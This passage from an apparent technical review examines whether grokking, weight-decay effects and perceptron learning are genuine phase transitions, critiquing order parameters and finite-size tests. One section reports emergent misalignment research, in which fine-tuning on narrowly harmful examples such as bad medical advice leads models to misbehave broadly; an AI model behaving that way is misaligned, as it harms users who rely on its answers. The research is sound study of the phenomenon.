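Near u = 0, the penalty grows as u², while the benefit of learning grows only as u³. Zero is therefore a local minimum for any positive γ, and the network must cross a barrier to start learning. With s = 1, the global minimum jumps from u ≈ 0.79 to u = 0 as γ rises past about 0.40. Just before the jump, the network still produces half of the correct output. The slope of L with respect to γ drops from about 1.9 to 0 at the jump, so the transition is first-order.

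Ziyin and Ueda find the same pattern in their larger networks:

| Hidden layers | Best solution as weight decay increases | Order of transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | Shrinks but never reaches zero | No transition |
| One | Shrinks continuously to zero | Second |
| Two or more | Jumps to zero | First |
| Limit of infinitely many | Is zero for any positive weight decay | Zeroth: L itself jumps |

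The three-weight example also predicts hysteresis. The learned solution remains a local minimum until γ reaches about 0.47, although zero is the better solution above 0.40. If γ then falls, a network at zero stays there, because zero remains a local minimum. Ziyin and Ueda saw signs of such trapping when they trained two groups of networks with two hidden layers, one from small starting weights and the other from larger ones. Over a wide range of γ, one group got stuck in a suboptimal solution.

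Their formal definition of an order parameter requires less than their example provides. They call a number b computed from the weights an order parameter if some function of b and γ has the same minimum as the full loss at every γ. Any number computed from the weights satisfies this, because the lowest loss among all weight settings with a given value of b is a function of b and γ, and its minimum over b is the minimum of the full loss. Their own b, the size of the last layer's weights divided by the network's width, is a good choice because it is zero exactly when that layer is switched off. They also derive an explicit formula for the loss as a function of b.

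The proofs about the order of the transition cover only linear networks. In experiments with the smooth tanh activation function, Ziyin and Ueda found a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order transition with two. They warn that the theory may not apply to the widely used ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. The theory's two phases are very basic, since one is a network that always outputs zero. The theory rigorously describes a phase transition in a learning system, but it does not explain how a language model that already works acquires a new ability.

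### Comparing everything a model writes

Arnold and colleagues avoid choosing an order parameter by comparing a language model's whole output distribution at different values of a control parameter. At each candidate point, they pool the outputs for a few values just below it and a few just above it, and calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell from a piece of text which side it came from. The score is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap, and a peak in the score marks a possible transition.

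This method can find changes that nobody thought to look for, but a peak only shows that the output changes faster there than nearby. Spins that do not interact also produce a peak. Their average, tanh h, is steepest at h = 0, so a small change in the field h is easiest to detect there. For N such spins and small steps in h, the score is proportional to N(1 − tanh² h). Doubling N doubles the height of the peak but leaves its width unchanged.

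Even a peak that grows with the length of the text is weak evidence, because a longer text gives the classifier more information. To be stronger evidence, the peak would have to grow faster than the number of tokens or get narrower. Arnold and colleagues mostly used outputs of ten tokens and did not test for either.

Arnold and colleagues' experiments with sampling temperature show why this matters. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. For one prompt, the output of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters had peaks near temperatures of 0.02 and 0.5. They describe three phases, in which the text is frozen, coherent and disordered, but add that the upper peak is perhaps better described as a crossover. They saw a similar peak in a simple model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency.

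They also compared outputs from different points in training. With short prompts such as "I" or "?", clear peaks appeared near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single saved version of the model that differed from the versions just before and after it, which resembled each other. The model had briefly changed its behaviour and then largely changed back, so these peaks do not separate two phases. Pooling six saved versions on each side makes the method less sensitive to such outliers.

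### Word statistics in a small transformer

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* chooses an order parameter. It follows a character-level transformer with 3.6 million parameters as it learns to write in the style of Shakespeare. The paper divides the network's output into windows of 21 words and counts how many words in each window also occur in the training text. It calls these words correct and all others incorrect.

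The order parameter is the index of dispersion, the variance of this count divided by its mean. For rare, independent events the index is 1. Around epochs 230 to 250, the index for correct words moved back towards 1 and then settled below it, while the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. The average length of correct words also grew from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. The paper interprets the change in the two indices as a shift from random to regular use of correct words.

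Rising accuracy alone can produce the same shift without any new regularity. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so the index is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. A brief increase in errors would also push the index for correct words back towards 1. Detecting regularity in the correct words would therefore require comparing their index with 1 − p instead of with 1.

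The paper's second measure is the distance between the counts and a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. This distance would also change as p rises, so its agreement with the index adds little evidence. The increase in word length is a better sign that the network had started to write differently.

The paper also suggests that the transition is first-order, because the variety of incorrect words peaked around step 250 before it collapsed. On this view, the network had to get worse while it crossed a barrier. In Ziyin and Ueda's deeper networks, however, the barrier is in the loss, which rises slowly before it drops, whereas the small transformer's loss stayed smooth. The paper examines only one network size and leaves finite-size scaling to future work, so it documents only a fast change in the network's writing.

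### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. "Emergent" here means that the broad effect was unexpected, and does not imply a threshold in model size.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models of many sizes, some with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They report an abrupt change inside the model during fine-tuning, link it to an abrupt change in behaviour, and call both phase transitions. Finding misalignment at many sizes does not show that the change gets sharper as models grow.

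In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) define order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or how verbose an answer is, and have a language model score the answers. They then calculate how much of the total change in the output each order parameter captures. This works because replacing a text with a score discards information, so the scores can never differ more between two stages of training than the texts do.

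An order parameter defined in plain English is easy to understand and to fix in advance. But it does not identify a mechanism, and an alignment score is very close to the behaviour that needs explaining. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts can also make a gradual change look abrupt, as exact-match scoring does.

Arnold and Lörch found that the change in behaviour came later in training than the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss depends on the weights. Using that peak to date the transition would therefore place it too early. The two need not change at the same time, because the gradient is computed on the fine-tuning examples, while emergent misalignment concerns the model's answers to other questions.

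## Grokking as a test of the phase-transition claim

Researchers have come closest to applying the physicist's tests to grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The usual task is modular addition. The network has to add two numbers and subtract p if the total reaches p, so with p = 12, as on a clock, 7 + 8 is 3. Power and colleagues, who reported the effect in 2022, trained small networks on part of the table of all such sums. The networks soon got every training example right but failed on the sums they had not seen. After much more training, their accuracy on the unseen sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

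The task suits a finite-size test because the table has p² entries, the researcher chooses what fraction of them to train on, and increasing p gives a larger problem of the same kind.

### Gradual progress before the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds after it has grokked. To add a and b, the model represents each number as an angle on a circle, using sines and cosines at a few frequencies w. It combines the two angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, then scores each possible answer c using cos(w(a + b − c)) at those frequencies, so the correct sum scores highest.

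Because they knew the mechanism, they could measure it throughout training. They kept only the key frequencies in the network's output to see how well the circuit worked by itself, and removed only those frequencies to see how much the network still relied on memorization. The circuit grew gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Accuracy jumped only later, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been overwhelming the circuit's output.

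The jump in test accuracy is therefore a late sign of a change already under way, and test accuracy is a poor order parameter. This doesn't rule out a phase transition as the amount of training data varies.

The delay can also be explained without a transition. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study training with a small weight decay λ. The network first quickly reaches a solution to its training task, as if there were no weight decay. It then drifts slowly towards solutions with smaller weights, over a time of order 1/λ. Halving λ should thus roughly double both the delay and the duration of the drift. A rise in test accuracy that takes a tenth of the drift would still take a tenth of it at a smaller λ, so the rise need not become a step as λ approaches zero.

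### Three physical accounts

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) train networks with noisy gradient descent until the distribution of the weights settles. They then study how this distribution changes with the noise, the amount of data or the network's width, instead of with training time. In their first model, the network learns a "teacher" function that depends on a single direction in the input, and the order parameter Φ is the overlap between a neuron's weights and that direction. The probability of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of input dimensions.

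At first S is lowest at Φ = 0, where the neurons are not aligned with the teacher. With more data or less noise, two other minima near Φ = ±1 drop to the same height as the one at 0. When d is large, practically every neuron sits at one of the lowest minima, so a neuron that switches has to jump from one to another, which makes the transition first-order.

The neurons do not all switch at once, because those that have switched reduce the network's error, and this removes the advantage of switching for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to droplets forming in a vapour, where each droplet lowers the pressure that produced it. Over a range of the control parameter, some neurons have learned the teacher's direction and others have not. The network's output therefore changes slope at the transition but does not jump, even though each neuron is in one of two distinct states.

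They checked the theory on ensembles of 200 networks, starting with 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, then scaling everything up together. The transition, at a noise level of about 0.18, became sharper as size increased. This is good evidence for an abrupt change in what the network represents, but weaker evidence about grokking, because they say the approximation "washes out the generalization phenomena associated with Grokking". In their second model, which does modular addition with p = 401, the training set in the calculation includes every pair of numbers, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to. They report in an appendix that the same changes in representation occur with limited data, where training and test error differ.

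In *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) keep time as the control parameter and use models simple enough to solve. In the simplest, all positive examples lie to the right of a point ε on a line, and all negative examples lie to the left of −ε. The network has one adjustable parameter, the boundary b between the classes. Gradient descent moves b exponentially towards the average of the training inputs.

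Suppose this average is 0, b starts at 1, ε is 0.1 and the nearest positive training example is at 0.5. Then b = e^(−t). Training error reaches zero when b passes 0.5, at t = 0.69. About 16% of new examples are still on the wrong side then, because new examples can also fall between 0.1 and 0.5. Test error reaches zero only when b passes 0.1, at t = 2.3. Just before then, test error is proportional to the time remaining, so Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition with exponent 1.

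If the examples fill a ball in D dimensions, the error is the volume of a thin cap of the ball, and the exponent is (D + 1)/2. The exponent is lower if the data are concentrated at the edge. In one version of another task, learning a cellular automaton, the error jumps by 1/4 because a cell's neighbours can take only four combinations of values.

These exponents are exact, but they describe the shape of the data near the edge. b keeps slowing smoothly as it passes ε at the "critical" time, and the singularity arises because the error cannot fall below zero. No fluctuations diverge and no large number of parts acts together, so the process shares little more than the power law with a continuous transition in a magnet.

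Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare grokking to a liquid cooled so fast that it becomes a glass. The weights correspond to the particles and the training loss to the energy. Memorization corresponds to the rapid cooling, and generalization to the glass's slow relaxation towards a more stable arrangement. In this account, generalization is delayed because the cooling was fast, and the network need not cross any phase boundary. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues built an optimizer, WanD, that explores the weights differently and eliminates the delay.

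That result fits a glass, but it would also fit a first-order transition in which ordinary training gets stuck in the wrong phase. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues follow single trajectories rather than comparing independently trained networks, as physicists would compare copies of a glass. The glass account and Rubin and colleagues' account could both be right, because the first describes how training approaches equilibrium and the second describes equilibrium itself.

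### The finite-size test

Bi and colleagues test whether grokking has a transition at all before asking which kind. Their size variable is p, which is always prime so that the numbers have no smaller groups inside them, and their control parameter is f, the share of the table used for training. They train a two-layer transformer of width 128 for up to 40,000 steps and take measurements from the end of the run, to avoid using time as a control parameter.

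Their order parameter, the spectral head–tail contrast, describes the network's internal activity on held-out sums. The activity varies along 128 directions. Bi and colleagues rank these by how much of the variance each accounts for and calculate

m = ln(variance along the top 5 directions / variance along the other 123).

If the top five directions carry 90% of the variance, m is ln 9, or about 2.2. If all directions carry equal shares, m is about −3.2. A network that has learned the circle representation should concentrate its activity in a few directions and so have a high m. Bi and colleagues prefer m to measuring the frequencies directly because using m does not require assuming how the network solves the task.

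They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes p, from 53 to 251, and 10 training fractions, for a total of 6,500 networks for addition alone. The rise in m got steeper as p grew. The curves of a Binder-like ratio for different primes crossed near f = 0.39, with no significant drift as p increased. The variance of m between networks, which they use as a susceptibility, had a higher peak for larger p.

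To rule out a crossover, they fitted two curves to the height of this peak. One was a power of p, which grows without limit, and the other was proportional to 1 − e^(−bp), which levels off. They compared the fits by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which weighs a fit's errors against its number of parameters. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4, which indicates a better fit. With one peak for each of the 13 primes, this means the sum of squared errors was about 2.4 times as large for the levelling-off curve.

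A second round used six primes up to 397 and eleven closely spaced fractions. The crossings now clustered more tightly, around 0.418, and the comparison favored the power law by 16.8. In the first round, the lowest value of the Binder-like ratio extrapolated to about zero for infinite p, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order one. But the values of m from different networks had one peak, and the coexisting phases of a first-order transition should give two. Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved.

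### How far the inference holds

Bi and colleagues specified in advance which results would count against a phase transition, such as crossings that drift or a peak that stops growing. This is a clear improvement on fitting an S-curve to a single run, but several steps in their argument are weaker than the conclusion suggests.

The Binder-like ratio has the most basic problem. It uses averages of m² and m⁴ measured from zero, which has a physical meaning for a magnet, because up and down are equivalent, but not for a log-ratio. If Bi and colleagues had compared the average variance per direction in the two groups instead of the total variance, every m would have been higher by ln(123/5), or 3.2. That definition is equally natural and carries exactly the same information, but it can give a different ratio. A bell curve of values centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of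 0, while the same curve shifted by 3.2 gives 0.55. Such a shift can also move the crossings or make them disappear.

According to an appendix, the average of m is not zero, so the usual limiting values of 0 and 2/3 do not apply, though curves can still cross at a common point if m follows the standard scaling form. But that form multiplies m by a power of p, so if it holds for m, it generally fails for m + 3.2. The appendix gives no reason for choosing this zero point for m over another. Subtracting the average before calculating the ratio would have removed the problem.

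A minority of networks with unusual values can also produce a strongly negative minimum, without two equally stable phases. If a fifth of the networks have a high m and the rest are near zero, the ratio is 1 − 1/(3 × 0.2) = −0.67. One of the two tests for separate peaks required balanced numbers on both sides of a gap, so it might have missed a split of one to four. The minimum of −0.67 is also extrapolated rather than measured.

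The variance of m does not depend on where zero is, so this objection does not affect the test against a crossover. But Bi and colleagues fitted only one kind of crossover, the curve 1 − e^(−bp), which can at most double when p doubles. If the peak grows faster than that over the primes tested, the power law will fit better even if growth stops at p = 1,000. They acknowledge that this curve is a minimal alternative.

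Their susceptibility also lacks a factor that matters in physics. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of the magnetization per spin by the number of spins. Bi and colleagues instead multiply the variance of m by the number of networks, which is always 50. Magnetization per spin lies between −1 and 1, so its variance cannot grow indefinitely, even at a true transition. The variance of m can grow indefinitely, but only if the range of m widens with p. Some of the growth in their susceptibility may reflect a widening gap between networks that have grokked and those that have not.

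Raising p also increases the demand on the network's capacity and reduces how often it sees each training example. A network of width 128 can give each of 53 numbers its own independent direction, but not each of 397. Bi and colleagues warn that capacity might become a bottleneck far beyond their range, but their range already includes primes above and below 128. At f = 0.4, 40,000 steps of 512 examples cover the training set about 18,000 times for p = 53 and only about 325 times for p = 397. Some of the networks with larger p that had not grokked may just have needed more steps. Repeating the sweep with a higher step limit would show whether the boundary moves.

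The result also depends on smaller choices. The curves for different primes cross in more than one place, and Bi and colleagues selected a "dominant branch" to get the value of 0.390. An appendix gives a rough value of 0.411 for the original sweep. The result is similar if m compares the top three directions with the rest, but weaker if it compares the top ten. Subtraction is addition with the second number relabelled, yet its boundary is at 0.465, so the location must depend partly on how this network handles its inputs.

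Bi and colleagues tried to extract critical exponents but failed. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, and they claim no universality class. The evidence supports a change that sharpens as p increases over a sevenfold range, but it does not yet show that the sharpening would continue at larger p.

### Avalanches and renormalization

Two other papers from 2026 make stronger claims. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) adapts earthquake models, in which stress at one point spills over to its neighbours and may set off an avalanche. He places a network's weights on an artificial graph. If a weight's gradient is among the largest 10%, 30% of the gradient's value passes to the neighbouring weights, which may then pass some on in turn. He fits the size of the largest avalanche to N^D, where N is the number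 of weights, across eight networks with 81 to 2,001 weights. The exponent D rises from 0.90 before the network learns its task to 1.20 afterwards. Doubling the number of weights therefore makes the largest avalanche 1.9 times as large before learning and 2.3 times as large after it.

Wang treats D = 1 as the dividing line because random gradients give about 0.99. A value near 1 is expected because a tenth of the weights always start above the threshold. The rise to 1.20 suggests that gradients become more correlated, but a smoothly changing exponent can pass 1 without a singularity. The experiment also contains no grokking in the usual sense, because XOR has only four examples and Wang uses all four for both training and testing. He calls the change an "abrupt learning transition" and cites a companion study for the same pattern in modular addition.

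Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, try to renormalize a trained network. They train 30 networks, each with 500 hidden neurons, on half of the addition table modulo 97. Their order parameter is the sum of the squared weights. The training epoch stands in for temperature, and weight decay for the external field.

Renormalization merges neighbours, but neurons have no positions. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly each pair of neurons interacts through the loss and line the neurons up so that strongly coupled ones sit close together. They merge adjacent pairs and measure how two average coupling strengths change. From the growth rates they derive five critical exponents, which they compare with direct fits:

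| Exponent | What it describes | From merging neurons | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Variance of the loss | 0.556 | 0.549 |
| β | Sum of squared weights | 0.503 | 0.545 |
| γ | Variance of that sum | 0.438 | 0.480 |
| ν | Narrowing of the transition with p | 1.444 | 1.400 |
| δ | Response to weight decay | 1.870 | 2.001 |

The differences are only between 1% and 10%, but the left-hand set contains just two independent numbers, and these rest on very little data. Chen and colleagues fit 65 network states but weight them so heavily towards the centre that the nearest states in epoch get a weight of 0.21 and the nearest in weight decay get 0.05. The fit therefore uses the equivalent of about 2.3 equally weighted states, while each of the two fitted equations has three unknowns. The agreement would be stronger evidence if it held for a range of weightings.

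The direct fits are also fragile. Those for α, β and γ each cover only about a threefold range of distance from the supposed critical point, and many smooth curves look like power laws over so short a range. Chen and colleagues place the critical point at epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, but the variance of the order parameter peaks at epoch 118. In a large magnet, the variance would peak at the critical temperature. Here, γ describes the variance's decline after a peak 27 epochs before the supposed critical point.

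The method also requires a fixed point, at which merging leaves the couplings unchanged, and Chen and colleagues do not show that epoch 145 is one. It is also unclear whether their line of neurons is one-dimensional in the physicist's sense, because the closest pairs interact only 2.1 times as strongly as the most distant. A one-dimensional chain with short-range forces would have no transition above absolute zero, but if the forces are not short-range, one of the relations behind the exponents is no longer justified. Chen and colleagues call the description "effective" and stress that their networks are not samples from equilibrium.

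### Which results can be compared

| Account | Size variable | Control parameter | Order parameter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Input dimension or p, scaled together with width and noise | Noise, data or width | A neuron's overlap with the teacher, or its Fourier amplitude | First-order in mean-field theory |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | None in the solvable models | Training time | Test error | Second-order, with a jump in one case |
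| Zhang and colleagues | Not needed for relaxation | Speed of "cooling" | Not needed for relaxation | Glassy relaxation |
| Bi and colleagues | p | Training fraction | Spectral head–tail contrast | Transition favoured, order unresolved |
| Wang | Number of weights | Training time | Avalanche exponent D | "Dimensional" transition |
| Chen and colleagues | p, for ν only | Epoch and weight decay | Sum of squared weights | Effective critical exponents |

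No two rows match, and even studies that share an entry may measure different things. Bi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both use modular addition and vary p. But Chen and colleagues train on half of the addition table, which is above the boundary that Bi and colleagues found near 0.4, and all 30 of their main runs generalize. If that boundary also applied to Chen and colleagues' network, their entire "transition" would occur within a single phase, and the two exponents called ν would describe different things.

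WanD finds networks that generalize with large weights, and Zhang and colleagues present these as counterexamples to explaining grokking by weight size alone. Chen and colleagues' order parameter, the sum of squared weights, may therefore follow grokking under one optimizer but not reliably distinguish memorizing networks from generalizing ones.

The missing second peak in Bi and colleagues' data is consistent with Rubin and colleagues' first-order transition, because in that theory the two phases coexist among the neurons of one network. In a large system, every network should have nearly the same share of switched neurons, so a measurement of whole networks would show one peak. The second peak should appear in a histogram of single neurons.

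Chen and colleagues already have most of what they would need to make such a histogram. Their network has the same form as the network in Rubin and colleagues' theory of modular addition, with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and they recorded each neuron's weights before adding up the squares. Measuring those neurons' Fourier amplitudes after training has settled, at several noise levels and several values of p, would show whether the amplitudes split into two groups and whether the split gets cleaner as p grows.

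## Phase transitions derived by the replica method and how much of them is proved

Since the 1980s, physicists have studied a setting simpler than grokking, in which the size variable, the control parameter and the order parameter are all easy to identify. One network, the teacher, has hidden weights and uses them to label random inputs. A second network, the student, has to learn the teacher's rule from the labelled examples. Each input has d components, and there are n = αd examples. The control parameter is α, and in the thermodynamic limit n and d grow without limit while α stays fixed.

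The simplest network of this kind is the perceptron, which multiplies each component of its input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the sum. The order parameter is the overlap q between student and teacher, the average product of their corresponding weights. If the weights are +1 or −1, q is 1 when the two networks agree on every weight, and 0 when they agree on half, as they would if the student guessed. Two perceptrons with overlap q disagree on a fraction arccos(q)/π of random inputs. A student with 95% of the weights right has q = 0.9 and gets 14% of new inputs wrong.

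Physicists have derived many phase transitions in such models, mostly with the replica method. The method has a very good record, but nobody has justified all its steps in general, so mathematicians have had to prove its predictions one at a time by other means.

### The replica method

Let Z be the number of weight settings that fit all the examples. Z usually grows or shrinks exponentially with d, so the average of ln Z shows how large Z is for a typical set of examples. The average of Z is easy to calculate but misleading. Suppose the weights are ±1 and each label is decided by a coin toss. Each weight setting fits each example with probability 1/2, so the average of Z is 2^d × 2^(−n), or 2^(d(1−α)). With d = 1,000 and α = 0.9 this is about 10³⁰, yet almost every such set of examples probably has no solution. The average is large only because a few exceptional sets have enormous numbers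 of solutions.

The logarithm is hard to average directly, so the replica method uses powers of Z instead:

average of ln Z = limit of (average of Z^r − 1)/r as r goes to 0.

This is exact, because Z^r = e^(r ln Z), which is nearly 1 + r ln Z when r is small. If r is a whole number, Z^r counts the ways to choose r students, called replicas, that all fit the same examples. The chance that all of them fit a random example depends only on their overlaps with one another, so the average of Z^r becomes a sum over possible tables of overlaps. When d is large, one table dominates the sum. Physicists find this table, write the result as a formula in r, and let r go to zero.

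The thesis *Finite Size Corrections to Disordered Systems* (2015) lists three places where the replica calculation loses rigour. The first is the step from whole-number r to r = 0. The calculation gives the average of Z^r for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but many functions share those values. For example, adding sin(πr) to a formula leaves its values at whole numbers unchanged but raises its slope at zero by π. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) describes this step as arguably the most heuristic, because the continuation is often not unique.

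Another gap is the order of the limits. The identity requires r to go to zero while d is still finite, but in the calculation d goes to infinity first. Changing the order can change the result. For example, rd/(1 + rd) goes to 0 if r goes to zero first and to 1 if d goes to infinity first.

Physicists cannot search all possible tables of overlaps, so they assume a form for the table. The simplest assumption is replica symmetry, in which every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. This seems natural because the replicas are interchangeable.

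According to the thesis, some replica predictions turned out to be right decades later and none turned out to be wrong. This can only be true of predictions made with the right table, because assuming replica symmetry has led to wrong answers.

### When the replicas are not symmetric

In 1975, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick applied replica symmetry to a spin glass, a magnet in which some pairs of spins favour pointing the same way and others favour opposite directions. In their model, every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. Their formula gave a negative entropy near absolute zero, which meant that something in the calculation was wrong. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the spins, and since there is always at least one arrangement, it can't be less than ln 1 = 0.

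In his *Nobel Lecture* (2023), Giorgio Parisi recounts that Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless located the mistake in the symmetric table of overlaps but could not say which table should replace it. Parisi's solution, called replica symmetry breaking, sorts the replicas into groups. Replicas in the same group overlap more than replicas in different groups, and each group divides into smaller groups in the same way, without end. Physically, the low-energy arrangements fall into clusters, and two copies of the system overlap more if they are in the same cluster.

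Parisi's formula for the free energy at first met with scepticism. *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (2024) suggests that this was partly because the formula takes a minimum where one would expect a maximum. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that the free energy per spin has a limit. Guerra then proved that Parisi's formula bounds this limit from one side, and in 2006 Michel Talagrand proved the matching bound from the other. *Introduction to the SK model* (2014) points out that their approach established the formula without explaining why the clusters are nested.

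These proofs do not use the replica calculation, and *Injectivity of ReLU networks* describes a rigorous treatment of the method itself as still out of reach. The earlier successes therefore make a new replica prediction more credible, but it still needs its own proof.

### How many random labels a perceptron can store

The oldest predictions for neural networks concern memory. The labels are chosen by coin toss rather than by a teacher, and the capacity is the largest α at which some setting of the weights still fits all the examples. In the spherical perceptron, the weights can be any real numbers, but only their direction matters, so they can be placed on a sphere. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Gardner used the replica method to calculate that this perceptron's capacity is 2.

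In this case the right answer was already available. In 1965, Thomas Cover had counted how many of the 2^n possible labellings of n inputs a perceptron can produce. If no d of the inputs lie in a common plane through the origin (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), the number is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chance that a perceptron can fit random labels is therefore the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At n = 2d this is exactly one half, which agrees with Gardner's result.

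Cover's count, which doesn't use replicas, also shows how the transition sharpens as d grows. With d = 100, the chance of a fit falls from about 90% to 10% as α goes from 1.82 to 2.18. With d = 10,000, the same drop occurs between 1.98 and 2.02. The width of this range shrinks as d^(−1/2), so this is a true phase transition with a known finite-size scaling law.

Gardner's method also gives the capacity when the perceptron must classify every example correctly by some margin κ, a case Cover's count does not include. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved this prediction for all κ ≥ 0. According to *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024), the proofs use the convexity of this problem. Convexity here means that if two weight settings work, so does any mixture of them, after rescaling.

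This argument fails if the weights have to be ±1, because a mixture of two such settings is usually not a permitted setting. For these binary weights, replica symmetry predicts a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27, as *Discrete perceptrons* (2013) recounts. That cannot be right, because above α = 1 the average number of solutions, 2^(d(1−α)), goes to zero as d grows, so almost no set of examples has one. In 1989, Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard instead took the capacity to be the α at which the replica-symmetric entropy reaches zero, about 0.833. Between 0.833 and 1.27 this entropy is negative, which would mean less than one solution.

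### The proof for binary weights

Mathematicians have come close to proving the figure of 0.833. For small α, Talagrand showed that the replica-symmetric entropy is correct, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*, extended this to a wider class of models. To reach the capacity, one would like to use the inequality

P(Z > 0) ≥ (average of Z)² / (average of Z²),

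which guarantees a solution with some probability if Z does not vary too much. But exceptional sets of examples dominate both averages, and the right-hand side goes to zero.

*Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) gets around this. The centre of the cloud of solutions varies from one set of examples to another, which spoils the averages. Ding and Sun run an algorithm that estimates the centre and average only over examples consistent with its output. This proves that for any α below 0.833, the probability that a solution exists stays above some positive constant. *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019) and a later paper by Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun showed that the change from solvable to unsolvable is sharp, which raises this probability to nearly 1.

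Huang proved the other half, that above 0.833 the probability of a solution goes to zero. Both halves are conditional. Ding and Sun assume that an explicit function of one variable has its maximum at zero, and Huang assumes that an explicit function of two variables is never positive. Computer plots support both assumptions, but ordinary numerical integration can't rule out rounding errors or a narrow peak between the points it samples. Huang reports that the best upper bound without these assumptions is 0.847. The unconditional lower bound is only some unspecified positive number.

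*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, July 2026) claims to verify both assumptions. Shmalo uses interval arithmetic, in which the computer works with ranges that are certain to contain the true values. Huang's function is defined on an infinite plane, which no computer can search piece by piece, so Shmalo changes coordinates to fit the plane into a bounded region. He also found that some constants in the preprint by Ding and Sun fail when computed this way, and replaced that part of the argument. If the proof holds, it establishes the capacity, which lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. Shmalo states that nobody has yet independently reproduced or peer-reviewed the proof.

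*Binary perceptrons capacity via fully lifted random duality theory* (Stojnic, 2023) obtains 0.8330786 by a different method that also depends on numerical evaluation. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) recovers Krauth and Mézard's formula by working out what changes when one weight or one example is added to a large system. This second result is weaker independent support because its derivation relies on choosing the same replica-symmetric form.

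A small change makes the problem much easier. *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (2019) considers perceptrons that must keep the absolute value of each weighted sum below a limit. If one weight setting works, so does the setting with every sign reversed. The solutions are therefore always centred at zero, and the simple inequality is enough to prove results that remain open for the ordinary perceptron.

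### The jump to perfect generalization

With a teacher, the teacher's own weights are always a solution, so the question is how many others exist. For binary weights, replica calculations from around 1990 predicted that the overlap q jumps to 1 at α ≈ 1.249. Exponentially many wrong students fit the examples below this value, but practically only the teacher does above it, and a student that finds the teacher's weights makes no further errors. A threshold above 1 makes sense because d binary weights contain d bits of information and each label provides at most one bit.

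Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, proved the formula behind this prediction. They treat a Bayesian student, which knows how the teacher's weights were distributed and how the labels depend on them. Z is now a weighted sum over all possible students, and for large d

(1/d) ln Z → max over q of min over s of [ψ(s) + αΨ(q) − sq/2].

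The function ψ depends only on the distribution of the weights, Ψ depends only on how the labels arise, and s is an auxiliary variable. The overlap is the value of q at the maximum. For binary weights there are two peaks, one at a partial overlap and one at q = 1. The first is higher when α is small, and the second is higher above α ≈ 1.249. The overlap therefore jumps to 1 at this value, so the transition is first-order.

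The proof gradually transforms the original problem into a simpler one, in which the student estimates each weight separately from a noisy measurement, and tracks how ln Z changes. It relies on the student knowing the teacher's distribution, which makes the teacher look like any other weight setting drawn at random from the Bayesian distribution. Two random students therefore overlap as much with each other as either does with the teacher, and a single q describes both overlaps. This is why replica symmetry gives the right answer here but fails for spin glasses. The theorem establishes the formula, but the number 1.249 comes from evaluating it numerically without formal error bounds.

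### What is possible and what an algorithm can do

Even if the examples determine the teacher, finding it may not be feasible. With d = 1,000, there are 2^1000 weight settings to check. Barbier and colleagues therefore compare the optimal student with an efficient algorithm, generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), which repeatedly updates its estimate of each weight using all the examples. For large d, an exact rule gives the estimate's overlap with the teacher after every step. The points where the algorithm can settle are the flat points of the same function of q and s.

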